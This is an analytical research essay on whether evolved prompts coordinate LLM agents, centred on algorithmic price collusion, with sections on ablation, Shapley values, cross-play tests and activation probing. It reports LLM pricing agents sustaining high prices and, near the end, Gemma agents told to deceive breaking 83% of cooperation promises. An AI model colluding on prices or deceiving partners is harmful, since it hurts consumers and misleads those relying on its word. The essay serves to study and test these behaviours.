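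The order of the rules explains why. Rule 1 requires an agent to deposit anything it carries that its team needs. If it carries nothing useful and is standing on a needed resource, rule 3 requires it to gather. Otherwise, rule 4 requires it to move towards the resource its team is furthest short of. These three rules cover every situation until the team's project is complete, and an agent has only one action per turn. If the agents followed the order strictly, they would never reach the instructions to give resources away or report a rich cluster.

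The written rules could explain in two ways why the agents broadcast so little. Rules 5 and 6 discourage unnecessary broadcasts, and rules 1, 3 and 4 leave no turns for them. The three broadcasts show that the agents did not follow the rules strictly, because an agent standing on a pile of stone should have been gathering or depositing. Another 15% of actions were rests or invalid moves, which no rule recommends, though some of these may have been failed attempts to follow a rule.

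#### The search history

The researchers attribute the last improvement in the search, from 0.517 to 0.577, to "Deposit First". But the two scores belong to different populations. The constitution that scored 0.517 came from island 1, and "Deposit First" later appeared on island 0, where the best earlier score listed is 0.254. The last step raised the score by about 0.32 if the winning constitution descended from the one that scored 0.254, or by about 0.06 if its parent had migrated from island 1. The optimiser could also change other rules in the same rewrite.

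The paper associates the jump to 0.517 with dynamic targeting, the subject of rule 4. A separate search with a single population reached 0.536. Apparently a constitution can do nearly as well as the winner in several ways, so it is risky to credit any one rule.

#### Counts that don't add up

The check is harder because the description of the environment doesn't fit the published results. As noted earlier, the reported productivity is too high for the turns available, and the action counts don't resolve the discrepancy. Agents gathered an average of 15.3 times each, or about 92 times in a run, so each gathering would have had to bring in about three units to reach the roughly 273 deposited, but the description allows only one.

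The average agent also made 18.3 deposits. Its gatherings and deposits add up to 33.6 actions, but eliminations leave the average agent only 30 turns. If the figures describe agents that lasted all 40 turns, gatherings and deposits make up 84% of their actions. That matches the published share of productive actions, which is supposed to include movement too. These agents would then have had almost no turns left for moving, so rule 4 would have had little effect.

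Even the benefit of "Deposit First" depends on how much an agent can deposit in one turn, which is not reported. Agents have unlimited carrying capacity, so if one deposit can transfer everything an agent holds, gathering ten times and then depositing takes 11 turns, while depositing after every gathering takes 20. The rule would slow the team down unless each deposit moves only one unit or agents would otherwise forget to deposit. The published code or logs could settle whether the rule helps, but a run without it would be a more direct test.

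A run with no constitution would be just as useful. The search started from instructions to sabotage and hoard, so some of its early progress came from removing bad advice. GPT-OSS-120B, given only a description of the game, might gather, deposit and leave others alone. Without that baseline, we don't know how much of the final score comes from the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Removing one rule at a time

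The obvious next experiment is to delete each rule in turn and rerun the simulation. For the constitution, this would require eight versions, including the complete one. Ten runs of each would make 80 simulations, fewer than half of the roughly 180 in the original search. The evolved constitution's scores varied so little (standard deviation 0.008) that ten runs would probably be enough to detect a change of 0.01, provided the shortened versions were equally stable.

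This experiment has a serious blind spot, however. Suppose a constitution contains two rules, and either is enough to stop agents from wasting turns on messages. Rule A requires agents to deposit at once, and rule B forbids broadcasts. The scores might be:

| Rules in the constitution | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.55 |

Deleting either A or B from the full constitution changes nothing, because the other rule is still there. A researcher who removed one rule at a time would conclude that both are useless, although together they account for the whole gain of 0.30.

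The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors, avoids this mistake. To compute it, one adds the rules in every possible order, measures how much each rule raises the score, and averages that rule's increases across the orders. Whichever of A and B is added first raises the score by 0.30, and the other adds nothing. Each rule therefore gets (0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.15, and the two values add up to the full gain.

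For n rules, the value of rule i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other rules, |S| is the number of rules in S, and v is the average score with those rules in the prompt. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the rules in S come before rule i.

A Shapley value doesn't reveal how the rules work together, though. Imagine that A and B are useless separately and raise the score to 0.55 only in combination. Deleting either one would now cost 0.30, so the two effects would add up to twice the real gain. The Shapley values would still be 0.15 each. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher can calculate the interaction:

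v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This value is −0.30 when either rule is enough and +0.30 when both are necessary. Deleting one of the rules would not change what the agents do in the first case, but their coordination would collapse in the second.

*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much the combination can matter, although it tests parts of a prompt optimiser rather than rules in a prompt. It reports accuracy for all eight combinations of three additions to GEPA on a tweet-classification task. One addition, writing candidates with four different strategies, lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on its own. Yet accuracy rose by 6.2 points with all three additions and by only 2.2 without this one, a difference of 4 points. Its Shapley value, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.2. Depending on the method, the same part looks harmful,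 essential or almost irrelevant. Some of this may be noise, since each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

Seven rules have 128 combinations, and running each combination ten times would take 1,280 simulations. The researchers behind the constitution put the cost of a search at $50 to $100 in model fees, so the full experiment might cost an affordable $350 to $700. A page of pricing advice with 30 instructions has over a billion combinations, so a researcher would have to test a sample or first group related instructions.

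Experiments that delete a rule should measure the agents' behavior as well as their score. Deleting "Report Rich Cluster" might change the score because the agents broadcast less, or because the remaining rules are easier to follow. If the rule works as written, deleting it should also change the number of broadcasts. In the pricing prompt, removing the advice to follow rivals upward should make a seller less likely to raise its price after its rival does, whatever happens to profit.

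### Why redundant rules are likely

Optimisers tend to accumulate overlapping advice, so the blind spot matters more often than it would if they wrote only what was necessary. In the ESPO study, Liu and colleagues compared GEPA with their own method on seven benchmarks, starting from deliberately poor prompts. GEPA's final prompts averaged 1,878 characters and 70.9% accuracy, while their method's averaged 1,004 characters and 74.7%.

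One of GEPA's prompts, for judging the sentiment of tweets, contained separate warnings about sarcasm, the word "but", negation, emoji, ambiguous cases, the phrase "not bad" and rhetorical questions. A shorter prompt that covered sarcasm, rhetorical questions and "not bad" in two sentences was more accurate (74.8% compared with 68.6%).

Liu and colleagues argue that small batches lead an optimiser to write a separate rule for each symptom of the same underlying problem, because it sees only a few errors at a time. They estimate that GEPA needs about 15 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing every type of error. Tian's optimiser has even less information for each rewrite, since it reads only one seller's record.

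The comparison between the two methods can't show that length was the problem, because they differ in other ways. Running GEPA with a limit on prompt length was a better test. The prompts came out 38% shorter, and average accuracy was practically unchanged at 71.0%. But accuracy fell 4.2 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, where the prompt shrank from 2,845 characters to 751. Some of the extra text in that prompt was probably useful. The length-limited run also wrote new prompts instead of trimming the old ones, so we can't tell from it which of the original lines were redundant.

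Biddulph and Carroll's shortening method is better suited to finding redundant rules, because it deletes several segments at once and could show that either of two rules is enough. But it would still keep only one of them, so someone who read the shortened prompt might conclude that only that rule had mattered, even though the agents had been acting on both.

### Asking the model which part mattered

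Asking the acting model which part of its prompt affects it most takes much less work. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether models can answer this question. They divided short prompts into three components, removed each one in turn, and sampled the model's answers to see which removal changed them most often. In a separate conversation, they showed the model the full prompt and asked it which component's removal would have that effect.

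Six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.81 on this task, where 1 is a perfect score. Rewording the question made little difference. But 0.81 overstates their ability, because a predictor that always gave the most common answer would also be right some of the time. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the score of such a predictor on a broader set of nine tasks about models' own behaviour. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored only 0.147 above this predictor on average.

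One of Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes is especially relevant to reading prompts. When Zeng and colleagues asked which component of a prompt mattered most, Claude chose an instruction that it had ignored. The prompt asked how many hours two people need for a jigsaw puzzle and ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude gave the correct answer, 1, in all five samples, with or without that instruction. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five answers, mostly to 60, the number of minutes.

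A human reader would probably have made the same choice, because the instruction is explicit and unusual and the unit of the answer is easy to overlook. In a pricing prompt, a memorable rule about ratchets or cliffs could similarly distract a reader from a dull line that accounts for most of the agents' behavior.

The models also had no reliable advantage in predicting their own behaviour. After training on such questions, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although in one other pairing a model predicted itself better than an outsider did. A seller's explanation of its prompt may therefore be no better than one from another capable model that has read the same text.

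The test prompts were short and required a single answer, whereas a seller makes 30 decisions with a page of advice in its prompt. Zeng and colleagues also determined the correct answers by removing one component at a time, which has the same limitation as single-rule ablation: if either of two rules is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so asking about either rule's effect gives no useful answer. They suggest treating self-reports as hypotheses to check. When a long pricing prompt has too many combinations of rules to test, a seller's self-report could at least help a researcher decide which rules to remove first.

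## Is the shared text what coordinates the agents?

The fourth premise is that the agents' choices fit together because they share the same text. It fails if two sellers would do just as well with different pages of good advice. Neither Tian nor Kumar, Saito and colleagues report testing this, but research on other agents shows what a test would need.

### Four kinds of coordination

Researchers use the word "coordination" for at least four different things:

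- *A convention.* Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light. Bob sees only the light and has to guess the animal. "On means cat" works perfectly, and so does "on means dog", provided both players use the same one.
- *A common signal.* In a game from Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, three players each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority share a prize. An adviser can pick a number at random and give it to all three. No player gains by disobeying while the others obey, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. In Tian's market, the period number could be such a signal, since both sellers see it and the prompt advises them to stop experimenting late in the run.
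- *A threat of punishment.* In the example market from the first section, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 gains 7 in that period. If the rival then charges 1.47 for one period, the most the seller can earn is 22 instead of 34, so the cut doesn't pay.
- *Similar behaviour by similar agents.* Two identical programs may always try the same prices at the same time. Each sees a profit of 22 at 1.47 and 34 at 1.92, and never discovers that it could earn 41 by undercutting alone. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, cite earlier work showing that this can happen.

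A shared text matters most for a convention, because a convention fails if the players have different versions of it. A threat can work between sellers with completely different prompts, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. Agents can behave similarly because they share a text or because they run on the same model.

### High prices and forced price cuts

Any of these could keep two sellers at 1.92, and so could a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) discusses an earlier simulation in which learning programs restricted their output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger when the programs had no memory and were set to maximize only immediate profit. Such programs cannot punish a rival for what it did last period, so they had probably failed to find the best strategy.

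Calvano and colleagues therefore tested how their own programs responded to a price cut. These used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the sellers' recent prices. After each period, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

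The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate, and δ determines how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After hundreds of thousands of periods, pairs of programs typically settled on prices a little below the monopoly price. The researchers then forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level.

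*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that this is punishment, even though it looks like it. In the same market, a price war also follows when a program raises its price, which no cartel would want to punish. Pairs of strategies that are not punishment schemes can produce the same pattern. To rule them out, a researcher would have to check every possible deviation, which is feasible with two prices but not with the 15 in the usual set-up. Two programs that learn side by side can also make correlated errors in their estimates, and these errors alone can keep prices high.

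*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) applies a stricter test to language-model sellers. Several times in a run, the researchers clone the market and both sellers. In the clone, one seller cuts its price by 10% or switches to its most profitable reply, and both versions of the market then continue with the same random seeds. The researchers measure how far the rival's price falls for each unit of the cut and compare this with the response of a seller that always chooses its most profitable reply. In their two-seller markets, that benchmark response is between 0.29 and 0.43 when the first seller has switched to its own most profitable reply. They count a response as punishment only if it is clearly above zero and the cut is unprofitable.

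Sellers run by the small model Mistral 7B followed the other seller's price slightly, both up and down, but much less than a best reply would. GPT-4 did the same in the simulations of Fish and colleagues. Forward-looking Q-learning programs cut prices after a rise as well as after a cut, so they were reacting to any departure from the usual prices.

A forced price cut shows only how the rival responds. It would not detect the fear of retaliation that, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, partly keeps sellers like those Fish and colleagues studied from cutting prices. A thorough test would therefore combine forced cuts with implantation, but Tian reports neither.

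### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can stay high without threats even when both sellers are good at making money. In their model, one seller first adopts a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable response, which may be to draw its prices from a fixed distribution without ever looking at the first seller's prices.

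Suppose two sellers with no costs set prices from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the cheaper one gets every customer. Ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero. But suppose the first seller uses a learning algorithm, while the second tosses a coin each period and charges either 1 or 0.49. The first seller can charge 0.99, win half the time and earn 0.495 on average, or charge 0.48, always win and earn 0.48, so its algorithm learns to charge 0.99. Customers then pay 0.74 on average, and the second seller earns 0.245 on average. The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging 0.98, but the algorithm would learn to undercut that price too.

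The proofs cover any no-regret algorithm, and any second seller that earns at least as much as it would with random prices. The guaranteed price is only a small fraction of the monopoly price, though numerical results suggest the true figure is at least 74%. When both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms, the price does fall to the competitive level.

A pricing prompt without threats may therefore still help keep prices high. For example, advice to stay with what works could commit one seller to a pattern that the other adapts to. But in this model the sellers behave differently from each other, so giving both the same text would not obviously help.

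### What else the sellers have in common

Apart from the prompt, Tian's two sellers share a base model, an optimiser, and a market with a common price history. Any of these might coordinate the sellers.

The market could coordinate the agents, because when one seller raises its price, a rival's best reply is usually to charge more too. The base model is a strong candidate, since prices were high without an evolved prompt in Tian's study and with two different prompt openings in the study by Fish and colleagues. Differences between sellers also matter. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a patient seller paired with a short-sighted one settled at $1.65, below the collusive benchmark of $1.80. Prices were closer to the competitive level than with two similar sellers, but still above it.

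### The optimiser as coordinator

Tian's optimiser reads the two sellers' records and tries to raise their combined profit. A consultant who did this for two competing shops would look very much like the organiser of a cartel.

Shaki and colleagues analyse a general version of this situation, in which advisers instruct many clients who then play a game with one another. The clients obey, and each adviser tries to maximise its own clients' total payoff. They prove that, in a single round, shared instructions can change the possible equilibrium outcomes from those without advisers only if some adviser has clients in more than one role of the game.

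The example market shows why. Suppose each seller can charge only 1.92 or 1.66. The profits, with seller 1's first, are:

| | Seller 2 charges 1.92 | Seller 2 charges 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.92 | 34 and 34 | 20 and 41 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66 | 41 and 20 | 29 and 29 |

An adviser who works only for seller 1 recommends charging 1.66 whatever seller 2 does, because seller 1 then earns 41 rather than 34 if seller 2 charges 1.92, and 29 rather than 20 if seller 2 charges 1.66. Seller 2's adviser does the same, so both sellers earn 29. An adviser who works for both sellers recommends 1.92 to each, because their combined earnings are 68 if both charge 1.92, 61 if only one does, and 58 if both charge 1.66. If the sellers obey, this adviser doesn't need a threat, and two separate letters would work as well as a shared text.

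Tian's sellers might not obey, since their base prompt tells each of them to maximise its own user's profit. Outsiders can also exploit those who follow advice aimed at joint profit. In a prisoner's dilemma that Shaki and colleagues analyse, one adviser has 90% of the clients and tells them to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, while the other tells its clients to defect. The large adviser's clients get an average payoff of −2.3, compared with −0.4 for the small adviser's clients.

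We can't tell from the one-round result what happened in Tian's market, which ran for 30 periods. Shaki and colleagues also prove that if play continues indefinitely and the advisers are patient enough, separate advisers can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They do this by identifying any adviser that deviates and then punishing it. Steady high prices are therefore possible without a common optimiser, and only an experiment can show whether Tian's sellers needed one.

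### Pricing agents with different pasts

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether sellers can collude when they have not learned together. They measured collusion with an index:

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Q-learning programs that had trained as a pair could exceed 80% on this index. So could untrained programs that started from the same random strategy, a clear case of similar agents behaving similarly. Luo and colleagues excluded such pairs from their main comparison. They treated the choice of a starting strategy and a learning speed as a "meta-game" and looked for its equilibria. When the sellers had equal costs, the index was about 70% in one equilibrium and 50% in another. When their costs differed, collusion largely disappeared. They found no credible threats between the trained programs.

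They also tested language-model sellers, and the results count against the fourth premise as a general rule. GPT-5 mini, with no strategy hint and no earlier history, charged the competitive price unless prices started high. With the same instructions and a record of trading against a Q-learning program that colluded reliably, it came close to full collusion with a copy of itself. It came about as close with a GPT-5 mini seller that had different instructions (to predict its rival and find the best response) and a different history. So the same text led to competition or collusion depending on the history, and sellers with different texts could collude.

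The base model mattered too, since sellers running on the smaller GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price. These runs had only four price levels and 50 periods, so the sellers had far fewer ways to miscoordinate than Tian's sellers did.

### Agents that meet for the first time

If a shared text carries a convention, agents that have it should work well together and agents without it should struggle. Researchers test this with cross-play, which pairs separately developed agents. The aim is zero-shot coordination, in which such agents succeed together without having met or communicated before.

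In the full version of the cat-and-dog game, the pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Removing the wall is the sensible choice for players without a convention. But when Hayler and colleagues paired different frontier models, many used the light instead and scored well below 5 on average. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it naturally meant dog. GPT-5.2 had high failure rates in seven of nine such games.

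Sharing a base model did not solve the coordination problem. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it knew nothing about its partner, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. In that case, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Tian's sellers also ran on GPT-5.2, so it would be risky to assume that they coordinated simply by reasoning alike. Coordinating on prices is easier, however, because two sellers with roughly similar habits can both charge high prices without matching exactly.

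#### A shared text that discourages conventions

Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a shared set of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. The handwritten version warns against any signal or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this text, agents consistently removed the wall, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine games.

The researchers also evolved a version with a method loosely based on GEPA. GPT-5.4 rewrote the text, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs that played two of the games. The score measured how well programs from independent runs worked together. The resulting text is about a third as long as the handwritten one and begins with "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It outperformed the handwritten version when Grok played directly instead of writing programs.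 It also brought modest gains when different models played together, but not when separate programs written by one of those other models played with each other.

Unlike Tian's, this evolved shared prompt has cross-play evidence. It helps agents coordinate by steering them away from arbitrary conventions, but sometimes it does so too strongly. In games where agents could have formed a convention as they played, the handwritten text led them to keep choosing the safe option.

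#### Conventions in plain language

Newer models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write a program for playing a cooperative game, test it against itself and revise it. Each run had a differently worded prompt. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 231 points when paired with copies of themselves and 218 when paired with programs from other Fable runs. Standard reinforcement-learning agents scored 194 with their training partners and −30 with agents they hadn't trained with. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together.

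These programs shared no text and no optimiser. The models that wrote them may have shared knowledge from training, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge. But GPT-6 Astra's programs beat all the earlier methods in cross-play even though the model could not name any of the six layouts. Programs also worked well together on two new layouts.

The card game Hanabi provides the best evidence that a text can convey a convention. Players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints from their partners. Experienced players have written down conventions for interpreting these hints, and a hand-coded bot called Will-Hanabi follows some of them. With a description of the conventions, the average score of Fable's programs with this bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose from 7.42 to 18.54.

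With bots that had learned from records of human games, the description changed the scores by less than 1.5 points, raising them for two models and lowering them for two. A convention should produce this pattern, because it helps a lot when the partner follows it and little otherwise. Advice that simply made the programs better at Hanabi should have helped with both kinds of partner.

Chirra and colleagues also varied the models' objective. When the objective was only to score well with a copy of the model's own program, more capable models scored higher with the copy, but the gap between that score and their score with strangers was wider. Tian's loop has a similar objective, because both sellers always have the same prompt and model, so its prompt may contain habits that work only with a copy.

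### Programs and prompts

A fixed interpreter runs the programs in these experiments. The language model is not used after it has written a program, and the same inputs and random seed produce the same move. Chirra and colleagues could therefore run 1,024 games for each pairing without calling a language model. It would be just as easy to force a particular move or delete a line and observe the partner's response. If two robots run the same program, its text fully specifies what they have in common.

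A shared prompt doesn't do this, because a model has to interpret it again each period, along with everything else in the seller's input. A program can still be hard to understand, and Chirra and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret theirs.

### Measuring what a group adds

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures coordination without specifying its form in advance. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

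Behaving identically is a handicap in this game. If the target is 57 and all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50. If they all raise their guess to 6, the sum is 60, and if they all go back to 5, it is 50 again. To reach 57, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group as a whole predicts its own future with how well its members do separately:

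S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, adjusted for an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the group's error contains more information about the next error than the total from each guess taken separately. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and the outcome depends only on whether their choices differ. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both is enough to determine it.

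A high score can also arise by chance or because all the agents follow the same trend. Riedl therefore recalculated the measures after shuffling the data, either by mixing up which agent made which guess or by shifting the agents' histories in time relative to one another.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt only explained the game. A second prompt gave each agent a different persona, and a third also told agents to think about what the others might do. S was positive on average with all three. But in the shuffle test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so this evidence depends on pooling the groups.

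Riedl found a clearer difference when measuring how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted it only with the third prompt. The three agents' guesses did no better than those of the best pair among them, which suggests that the agents were all responding to the same feedback. The instruction seems to have helped them do this.

The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the prompts. As in Tian's experiment, the prompt apparently changed how the agents' choices fitted together without improving the overall result. Riedl's measures could show whether two sellers' prices are linked in a similar way, although 30 periods would give very little data. They would not show whether the link came from a convention, a threat or a common habit.

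### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better design than Tian's would vary the prompt, the base model and the optimiser one at a time. The outcomes could be the distance to monopoly profit, which Tian already measures, and price stability.

The simplest test is to compare runs in which both sellers, one seller or neither has the evolved prompt. Suppose the average distance is 10 with neither and 4 with both. If it is 7 when one seller has the prompt, each copy reduces the distance by 3, and there is no sign that sharing matters. If it is still 10 with one copy, the prompt reduces the distance only when both sellers have it. The sellers may share a convention, or holding a price steady may be profitable only when the rival does the same.

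To tell these apart, a researcher could run the whole search again and pair prompt A from one search with prompt B from the other. At least one search should use a different model as optimiser, because GPT-5.2 might write the same convention into both prompts. A further condition would replace one seller's base model, and another would give both sellers a placebo, such as a page of pricing tips that the optimiser wrote without seeing any sales records. The main explanations predict different results:

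| What coordinates the sellers | Only one seller has the prompt | Prompt A meets prompt B | One seller has a different base model | Both sellers have the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convention in the text | Little or no benefit | Worse than A with A or B with B | Benefit remains if both models read the text alike | No benefit |
| Advice that helps each seller separately | About half the benefit | As good as matching prompts | Benefit remains if the new model can use the advice | Benefit only if the tips are equally good |
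| The common base model | Same as with both | As good as matching prompts | Coordination weakens | Same as with the evolved prompt |
| The market itself | Same as with both | As good as matching prompts | Little change | Same as with the evolved prompt |

A separate comparison would test whether the optimiser coordinates the sellers. In one version, each seller would have its own optimiser, which reads only that seller's records and optimises only that seller's profit. In the other, a single optimiser would read both sellers' records and optimise their joint profit, but write a different prompt for each. If the optimiser coordinates the sellers, they should do well with the single optimiser and worse with separate ones. If they need a shared text, they should do badly in both versions.

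Forcing a seller to change its price in every condition would show whether a threat is involved. A rival that punishes should respond to a price cut more strongly than a best reply requires, and should not cut its own price after a rise. If only sellers with the evolved prompt respond this way, the prompt probably contains or triggers the threat, even if no sentence in it mentions one.

The experiment would need several searches, because a single search could produce an unusual prompt. Five searches the size of Tian's would take 3,600 seller decisions and 120 rewrites. Testing every pairing of the five prompts in the four test markets, with each mixed pair in both seat orders, would take another 6,000 decisions. The other conditions and repeated runs would add to this, but researchers could start with cross-play between separately evolved prompts, which tests the fourth premise most directly.

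## What measurements inside the model add

The experiments in the earlier sections changed the text that agents receive and recorded what the agents did. Anyone with a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. A mechanistic account of coordination would identify which activations represent the instruction, the agent's belief about its partner, and the agent's decision. It would also predict how changing those activations would change the agent's action.

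Neither Tian nor Kumar, Saito and colleagues offer such an account. Tian could not have, because OpenAI keeps GPT-5.2's weights private. Most research of this kind uses smaller models with public weights, and simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The two-price market in the previous section has the same structure, with 1.92 as cooperation and 1.66 as defection.

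### Probing and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the token's vector into a new one with thousands of numbers. Probing is a way to find out what information such a vector contains. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used it on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games against opponents whose strategies they could not see. To probe for a model's belief about its opponent, the researchers did the following:

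1. They generated 800 games against opponents whose strategies they knew.
2. They gave the model the rules and history of each game, and recorded a middle layer's activations, h, at the last token before the model named its move.
3. They fitted a formula, score = w·h + b, to predict the opponent's strategy from the activations. The list of numbers w is a direction in the space of activations. Fitting it leaves the model unchanged.
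4. They checked the predictions on games that had played no part in the fitting.

The researchers also asked the models about their opponents in plain words. They tested five hidden facts across three kinds of game, and the probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of them.

A probe can be accurate because it computes the answer itself, rather than reading it from the model. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the raw facts in the prompt, such as the list of past moves. This formula was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. For harder quantities, such as the game's equilibrium, it did hardly better than chance, so the model must have done some of the computation.

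Even then, the model may not use the information. Steering tests this by changing the activations:

1. Take the direction w from the probe.
2. Run the model on a new game and, at the same layer, replace h with h + αw, where α sets the strength of the change.
3. Record the probability of each move.
4. Compare these probabilities with the model's choices when the opponent really does have the strategy in question.

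Suppose the vector had only two numbers, h = (2, 1), with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The score would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding 3w would change the vector to (3.8, 3.4) and the score to 5. The rest of the model would then use the changed vector.

In the repeated games, steering moved the models' choices closer to the expected ones in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In a poker game with gpt-oss 20B, it did no better than chance. When Sobotka and colleagues instead wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, it influenced the models' choices much more strongly but did not consistently improve their payoffs. In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its own decoded belief than it did with its actual play. An agent's beliefs about its partner are therefore a poor basis for predicting what it will do.

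Another possible explanation for the weak effect of steering is that the direction that best predicts a belief is not the one the model uses when it chooses. Steering would then underestimate the belief's influence.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) probed the model while it reasoned and found a closer link between belief and action. When the opponent copied the model's last move, the model ended almost half of the rounds with a wrong belief about the opponent. When its belief was right, the model learned to cooperate in return. This correlation doesn't establish that the right belief led to cooperation, because a long run of cooperation could also make the opponent easier to identify.

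### How a model represents an instruction

An instruction also leaves a trace in the model's activations. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for this trace with pairs of tasks that share the same input, such as stating an adjective's comparative or its antonym. They ran the model on the full prompt and saved the activations at the last token of the instruction. They then replaced the instruction with a filler token and ran the model again, inserting the saved activations at the filler.

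The correct answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next words. The model had apparently formed a compact version of the instruction before it read the adjective. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this an instruction vector and argue that it selects which pathways in the later layers process the input.

Activations from two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Testing one layer at a time would therefore underestimate both, just as deleting a prompt's rules one at a time can be misleading. The experiments also used small models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and instructions of one or two sentences. A page of pricing advice with a dozen conditions may not have such a compact representation inside the model.

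A model's activations can carry a trace of an instruction that barely changes how the model processes a question. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the activations of 17 models with and without 20 short system prompts. At every layer, a probe could tell what kind of prompt the model had received, but many layers processed the user's question almost as they would have without the prompt. The researchers counted a layer as affected if its similarity to the no-prompt run fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts that assigned a persona affected about 50% of layers on average, compared with 7% for prompts about safety and 5% for prompts with almost no content.

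Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. But they tested the models on 100 general questions about facts, reasoning and creative writing, few of which would have called for a refusal. A rule that applies only in certain situations should have little effect outside them. Likewise, the advice in Tian's prompt to retreat after a collapse in sales should have no effect while sales are steady, so a measurement averaged over all periods could make the advice seem ineffective even if it works after a collapse.

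### Broken promises

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used a probe to look for an agent's decision. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning in private and sending each other one-sentence messages. Some were told to deceive their opponent. The program reversed 10% of all actions at random, so a player could defect by accident.

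The deceptive agents defected after 83% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1% for neutral agents and 0% for benevolent ones. Anyone who had read the prompts could have predicted this difference without looking at the activations.

It is harder to tell which of a deceptive agent's broken promises were deliberate. The researchers fitted classifiers to four sources of information and scored them by AUROC (also called AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than one from the other. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.0.

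| Source of information | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 | Not reported |
| Facts from the prompt, such as persona and past actions | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| The message to the opponent | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| The agent's private reasoning | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.65 |

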